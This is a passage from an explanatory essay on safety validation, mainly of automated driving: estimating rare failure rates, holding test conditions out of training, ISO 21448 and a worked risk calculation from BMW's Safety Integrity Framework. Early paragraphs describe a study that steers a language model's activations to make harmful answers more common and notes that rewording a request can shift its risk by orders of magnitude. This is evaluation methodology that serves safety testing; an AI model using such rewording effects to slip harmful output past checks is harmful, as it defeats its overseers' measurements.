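Jones and colleagues assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests, and did not study what happens when they don't. Their method can estimate how often a model will give a particular kind of bad answer to requests nobody has tried. Someone has to specify that kind of answer beforehand, so the method can't discover a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

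Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured such probabilities with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely from the original model. The original model's rate is then about (100/500)/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 tries, the original model would probably have given no harmful answers.

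This is the same kind of weighting as in the table of animals and snow. It works well here because a computer can calculate how likely each model is to give each answer. An error guesser who tests fog has to estimate how common fog is, and cannot weight a condition missing from the list. In the same study, rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so the risk of one wording doesn't reliably predict the risk of another.

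### When found conditions go into training

Engineers add the conditions they find to the training data. If the detector missed moose at dusk, they train it on pictures of moose at dusk, and it will probably improve. But it should now pass the old test even if it has learned to recognise only those pictures, so a pass is no longer independent evidence. The test can still catch the old failure if it returns.

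A team can keep some evidence independent by holding conditions back from training. It might train the model on 40 of the 58 conditions the two teams found and test it on the other 18. If the model also improves on those 18, it has probably learned something general. If it improves only on the 40, it has learned those cases, and the conditions nobody has found are probably as dangerous as before. The team can use the same 18 only once, because they stop being independent as soon as engineers use the results to make repairs.

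Retraining doesn't always work, either. Koopman cites a March 2026 report that a school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

A change to the system can also make an old test irrelevant. Hauer and colleagues imagine a car that changes lanes into a gap that is too small. The next version keeps a larger distance from other cars, so it stays in its lane during the same test. It passes, but the test no longer shows how it changes lanes. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that testers need to derive new test cases for each new system. The earlier estimates need new data too, because repairs change which failures are common.

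### How much weight guesses deserve in a safety case

According to Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, ISO 21448 allows both qualitative and quantitative acceptance criteria, and developers may analyse triggering conditions either way. The standard doesn't specify how much a safety case should rest on statistics.

People who want statistical evidence would use guesses to find faults but base the claim of safety on representative driving. They can object that even testing every scenario on a list doesn't show how often the system will crash. The usual reply is that enough driving would cost too much and that the software changes too often. Another contributor to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion accepts that the assumptions behind statistical safety calculations are normally wrong but still finds the calculations useful, because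 a company's claim is too optimistic if its evidence wouldn't support the claim even under ideal assumptions.

The alternative is to rely mainly on analysis of the design, as aviation does. The same contributor cites the claim that an airliner has less than a one in a billion chance of an accident per hour. Flights before certification add almost no support for such a claim, so it has to rest on other evidence. But the contributor and colleagues argued that this evidence did not make the claim plausible. A long list of guesses has the same weakness if the testers can't say what share of the risk it covers.

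*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that when hazardous scenarios have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown ones before release may cost too much, so field monitoring is necessary afterwards. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman treats the remote staff who help cars in situations they can't handle as essential to the safety system. These staff can help only if the car detects that it needs them, which is hardest in situations nobody foresaw. Reporting only an overall accident rate can also hide who bears the risk. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn that total risk can fall while some of it moves to other people.

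Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe an attempt to combine these approaches. BMW used the framework for a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Experts list dangerous scenarios, and engineers estimate the risk of each one from field data, experiments and simulations. For a sudden event, such as another car cutting in, the rate of injuries is

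rate of the scenario × probability of a dangerous response × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

Suppose a car cuts in dangerously once in 100 hours, the system brakes too late in 1 of 100,000 such cases, half of these end in a collision, and 1 collision in 100 causes a severe or fatal injury. That gives 0.5 such injuries per billion hours. The paper's illustrative figure for human drivers is 150 per billion hours. Showing by driving alone that a system has a lower rate than human drivers would take about 20 million hours without a severe or fatal injury.

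The framework needs less data because engineers can test the parts separately. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. After allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. To support the same estimate by testing the whole car, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops.

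Error guessing matters most for checking the assumption that the parts fail independently. If heavy spray blinds both the camera and the lidar in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the car will fail about 90 times as often as the calculation predicts. The framework therefore includes a separate analysis of how the parts' failures depend on each other, but that analysis can account for spray only if someone suspects it or has data that include it.

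A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated risk, however dangerous it is. Werling and colleagues say they know of no way to guarantee a complete list. They make omissions less likely by listing dangerous behaviours before their causes. For example, "the car fails to brake for an object in its lane" covers a moose in the road even if nobody has thought of moose, although engineers still need to know about moose to estimate how often the car will fail to brake.

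After release, BMW monitors the system for behaviour or surroundings that differ from its model, and can temporarily disable it on particular stretches of road. The monitoring records could also supply the sample of failures that Good–Turing estimation requires.
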